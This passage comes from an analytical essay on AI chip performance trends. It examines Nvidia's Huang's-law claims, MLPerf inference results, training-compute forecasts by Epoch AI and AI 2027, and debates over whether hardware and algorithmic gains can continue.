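All these trends use peak performance. Nvidia bases its ratings on a clock speed that a GPU can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, and the ratings can include features that few customers use. Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used structured sparsity for weights, because it required pruning and retraining the model. Timing a real program avoids these problems, but the result depends on software and on how many GPUs share the work.

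Both affect Huang's 2018 AlexNet comparison, in which the gain per GPU was about 60-fold. That figure is based on an original training time of six days. The AlexNet paper, as OpenAI quotes it, gave "between five and six days", so the gain could be as low as 50-fold.

A 60-fold gain between 2012 and 2018 is a doubling about every year, in line with Huang's law. Counting from 2010, when the older card in the comparison, the GTX 580, went on sale, gives a doubling every 1.35 years. Better software accounts for an unknown part of the gain. Huang credited "the entire stack", including memory, algorithms and the connections between chips, according to Fudzilla.

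Training times can fall even further without a new chip. NVIDIA trained ResNet-50, a later image-recognition network that became a standard test, in just under 24 hours on one V100 and in 108 minutes on a DGX-2, which has 16 V100s. A year later, NVIDIA (2019) reported training it in 80 seconds on a large cluster of V100s with newer software. More GPUs and better software alone made training about a thousand times faster than on one V100, the same factor as Dally's decade of chip improvements.

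### Inference and rack-scale systems

MLPerf gives a more controlled comparison because it fixes the model and the accuracy a system must reach. Companies can still improve their software between rounds, though. On the language model Llama 2 70B, the H100's throughput rose 1.5-fold in a year, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Blackwell platform sets new performance benchmark in MLPerf Inference v5.0*.

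In that round, a system with B200s generated three times as many tokens per second as one with H200s, a version of Hopper with more and faster memory. On the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, reached 30 times the throughput of earlier results. If those results came from the usual eight-GPU servers, the rack had nine times as many GPUs, and throughput per GPU rose about 3.3-fold.

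In later MLPerf results, Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, had 5.4 times the performance of Hopper. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* attributes a factor of nearly 1.5 to a software technique that reads prompts on one group of GPUs and writes the answers on another. Without it, the gain is about 3.6-fold over the three years between the two generations, or a doubling every 1.6 years. Part of this remaining gain comes from FP4, which Hopper lacks.

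Nvidia itself claims far larger gains for the same change of generation. In January 2025 Huang said the GB200 NVL72 was 30 to 40 times faster than the H100 at inference, according to TechSpot. The conditions Nvidia published for its 30-fold figure describe a projection of performance per GPU, compared with nine eight-GPU H100 servers, so the gain doesn't come from comparing a rack of GPUs with a single chip.

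The choice of task explains much of the gain. Nvidia assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, too large for one H100 server, and required a new token for each user every 50 milliseconds. GPUs that share a model must exchange data for every token. Those in the Blackwell rack did this over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections, while the H100 servers had to use a slower network. To meet the 50-millisecond limit, the H100s could serve only a few users at a time, which lowered their total output. Blackwell also ran in FP4. For training the same model on equal numbers of GPUs, Nvidia claimed only a fourfold gain.

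SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* isolates the effect of the rack. Both systems used Blackwell GPUs, FP4 and the same software, but the B200s were in separate servers whose network carried one-eighteenth as much data per GPU. The rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU when each user received 125 tokens per second. Huang's comparison therefore probably includes a large gain from better connections between GPUs, which wouldn't count under a law about individual chips.

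By March 2026 Huang was comparing systems by output per watt. He said in a keynote that the Blackwell rack was 35 times as good as the H200, and that SemiAnalysis had put the figure at 50 (NVIDIA, 2026). He applied the 35-fold gain to the faster services that customers pay most for. He also said software updates had raised output on the same hardware from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000. The ratio between two generations can therefore vary several-fold with the date of each measurement.

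The first results for Rubin show the same effect. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested an early Rubin rack on DeepSeek-R1 at about 150 tokens per second per user. It reported 10 times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack, using 2025 figures for the GB200 and NVFP4 on both systems. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300. Rubin's advantage was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and about fourfold near 200. It reached 5.4-fold at 300, but only because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

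This comparison keeps the model, number format and power constant, so it is a better test of hardware progress than Nvidia's 30-fold claim. It may understate Rubin's performance because engineers have had much longer to tune software for Blackwell.

The gain is smaller once cost is included. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data centre, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as many tokens on Rubin as on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times as many at 200. The two generations are about two years apart, so the improvement falls short of a doubling every two years at the lower speeds but exceeds it at 200 tokens per second.

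## How compute forecasts use hardware trends

Forecasters use hardware trends to estimate how much computation developers will be able to put into training a model. They count training compute in FLOP, a total rather than a speed, and calculate it like this:

training compute = spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training program achieves. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, gives enough detail to try the formula on a real model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in 72 days, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At Epoch's estimated 2024 price of $28,000 per H100, the chips cost about $450 million. Each does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The figures fit together if utilisation was 40 per cent:

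$450 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁰ × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If a developer spends the same amount on chips four years later and keeps utilisation and training time unchanged, the increase in training compute depends only on how fast performance per dollar has grown.

| Growth per year | Gain over four years | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 37%, near the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
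| 49%, Epoch AI's central estimate | 4.9 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 139%, from Huang's 2024 figures | 32 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The last row is a mistake because Huang compared the peak speed of single GPUs, while the formula needs speed per dollar. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price, according to Epoch AI, so a roughly 200-fold gain in performance becomes 37-fold per dollar, or 49 per cent a year over nine years. Huang's figures also count the switch from FP16 to FP4 as a gain.

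Speed per chip is the right measure for a forecast that multiplies it by the number of chips rather than by spending. But the forecaster then has to estimate how many of the newer, more expensive chips a budget will buy.

### The rates forecasters use

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean got this rate by multiplying annual growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold) by annual growth in chip production (1.65-fold).

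Efficiency here means speed per unit of chip area, so a bigger chip counts as more production. Dean took his figure of 1.35-fold efficiency growth a year from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, which is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. He expected production to be limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to the processor. He assumed that capacity for both would double every year, then reduced the rate because newer chips are harder to make.

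Dean also assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve about 1.4-fold a year, which is the Moore's law rate.

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays would stop training compute from continuing to grow about fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times Llama 3.1 405B, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the most likely constraint. To estimate the power needed, Epoch AI assumed that operations per watt would keep growing 28 per cent a year, for a fourfold gain by 2030. It added a factor of two for the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training and a factor of three for longer runs. Together these reduce the increase in power from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts, compared with Llama's 27 megawatts.

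Epoch counts the 8-bit switch once in this calculation, as a separate factor, and doesn't project further halvings from it. That avoids the main problem with Nvidia's series. The 28 per cent rate is probably too cautious, though. At the 55 per cent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best Nvidia GPUs, the same training run would need only about 1.6 gigawatts. But their trend includes the jump from tensor cores, so the actual rate is likely between the two.

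Neither Dean nor Epoch AI takes a growth rate from Huang's law, and both have so far underestimated growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis that month found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, above Dean's estimate of 2.25-fold. Epoch now estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, up from the fourfold it used in 2024.

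Dean's projected training runs look much too large, however. He projected 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that finished training in February 2026. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 40 times less than Dean's figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a LessWrong reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because Anthropic said only "most".

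Dean probably misjudged how much of its computing capacity a company would use to train one model. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the gap, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow about fourfold in 2026, faster than the 3.4-fold a year that Dean projected for the leading company.

### Better chips and more chips

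According to Epoch AI, developers have increased training compute by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. Compute grew fivefold a year, while the cost of training grew 3.5-fold. If the two trends cover similar models, compute per dollar grew about 1.43-fold a year. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At those rates, more compute per dollar accounts for a factor of about 8 and higher spending for about 1,300. If performance per dollar had grown at the rate in Huang's 2024 figures, costs would have needed to rise only 2.1-fold a year for the same growth in compute.

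Growth in compute can come mostly from higher spending in one year and mostly from better performance per dollar in the next. In Epoch's sales data, spending on AI chips rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2024, while performance per dollar rose 1.2-fold. The following year, as buyers switched to Blackwell, spending rose 1.6-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.9-fold.

Dally gives better chips a larger role. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said the compute needed to train a leading model had risen 10-million-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and a GPT model from about 2024. He attributed a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 to running many GPUs in parallel.

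But the 5,000-fold gain relies on FP4 and sparsity, while developers trained most models up to 2024 in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. It also relies on Blackwell, which first appears in Epoch's sales data in the last quarter of 2024. A fairer comparison is between Kepler's 4 TFLOP/s and the 1,000 TFLOP/s that the H100 reaches in 16-bit arithmetic. That is a 250-fold gain per GPU, which leaves a factor of 40,000 to come from more GPUs and longer training. On a logarithmic scale, better chips' share of the growth falls from 53 to 34 per cent.

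Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with AlexNet suggests that 40,000 is the right order of magnitude. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs for about six days, while Meta trained Llama on 16,000 GPUs for 72 days. That is 8,000 times as many GPUs for about 12 times as long, or about 96,000 times as much GPU time. This may exceed 40,000 partly because Llama used more compute than the last model on Dally's chart.

Better chips will matter more to compute growth if spending slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Current trends point to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch notes that companies could still increase the size of training runs by devoting a larger share of their chips to them.

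Some forecasters start by projecting electricity use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. Converting gigawatts into computing capacity still requires an assumption about how quickly chips improve. If the average chip in use becomes 28 per cent more efficient each year, capacity rises about 42-fold over five years. At 55 per cent, it rises about 110-fold.

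### Whether the gains can continue

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who helped develop low-precision methods for language models, thinks the gains in AI chip performance are nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that Nvidia has since relied on features it can add only once, including 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. He says any further change to number formats will either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory.

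Dettmers's deeper argument is that moving data limits chip performance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel across the chip from memory, and a larger memory is slower because its far end is further away. Designers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but couldn't keep them supplied with data. Dettmers expected improvements to whole racks to continue until 2026 or 2027. He also argued that better GPUs had been offsetting the exponentially rising cost of larger models, and that without further GPU improvements, scaling could continue for only another year or two.

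Epoch AI's price data contradicts the claim about 2018. Even without counting smaller number formats as a gain, the GB200 offers 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100. Nvidia released the two chips four years apart, so the improvement was about 28 per cent a year, which is slower than Moore's law but isn't a plateau. Dettmers's point about features that can't be repeated is better supported, since Dally himself says that instruction overhead is nearly gone.

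In a reply summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company, says that leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 per cent utilisation, and that inference is often below 10 per cent. He expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the lost speed.

Fu's argument is about utilisation, a different term in the formula. Raising it could make training faster even if chips stopped improving, but only up to a limit. At Epoch's rate of 49 per cent a year, going from 20 to 40 per cent utilisation would equal 1.7 years of hardware progress, and going from 20 to 100 per cent would equal only four. Some of the apparently unused capacity may also result from how chips are rated. Llama 3.1 reached 40 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic, but an FP8 run that processed data at the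 same speed would score 20 per cent, because the chip's rated speed is twice as high in FP8.

Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, and defended the point against Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Epoch's sales data support him. Blackwell chips didn't account for most spending until the second quarter of 2025, so the models available when Dettmers wrote were probably trained mostly on older GPUs.

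An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the growth in speed. It then assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In its median projection, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. Peak speed levels off at between 100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s.

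Later chips have already passed that ceiling in AI work. A Blackwell GPU reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The forecast covers only 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary circuits and excludes tensor cores, so this doesn't refute it. Nvidia rates the ordinary circuits of each GPU in the GB200 rack at 80 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, just below the projected range. A limit on general-purpose circuits is a poor guide to how fast specialised ones can become. The forecast also leaves out 3D chip designs, which stack circuits on top of one another.

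An end to transistor shrinking would still affect forecasts like Dean's. He attributed a factor of 1.7 in Rubin's expected gain to a newer manufacturing process, compared with 1.2 for larger dies and 1.1 for everything else. If transistors stop shrinking around 2030, most of his 1.35-fold annual improvement would have to come from a new source for the trend to continue into the next decade.

### Progress that hardware trends leave out

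Developers can also get more from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, through better algorithms or data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about six each year, which is faster than any hardware trend. Multiplying this by the fivefold annual growth in training compute gives a 30-fold annual increase in effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed with the previous year's methods. The 1.43-fold annual gain in compute per dollar accounts for only about a tenth of this increase on a logarithmic scale.

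Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Most leading labs keep their compute figures secret, so Epoch's fivefold trend may contain similar errors. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs grow little.

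Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in its model of the length of task that AI can complete. In the model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. If the model is right, better chips contribute more than a tenth of the growth in effective compute, because some algorithmic gains also depend on better chips.
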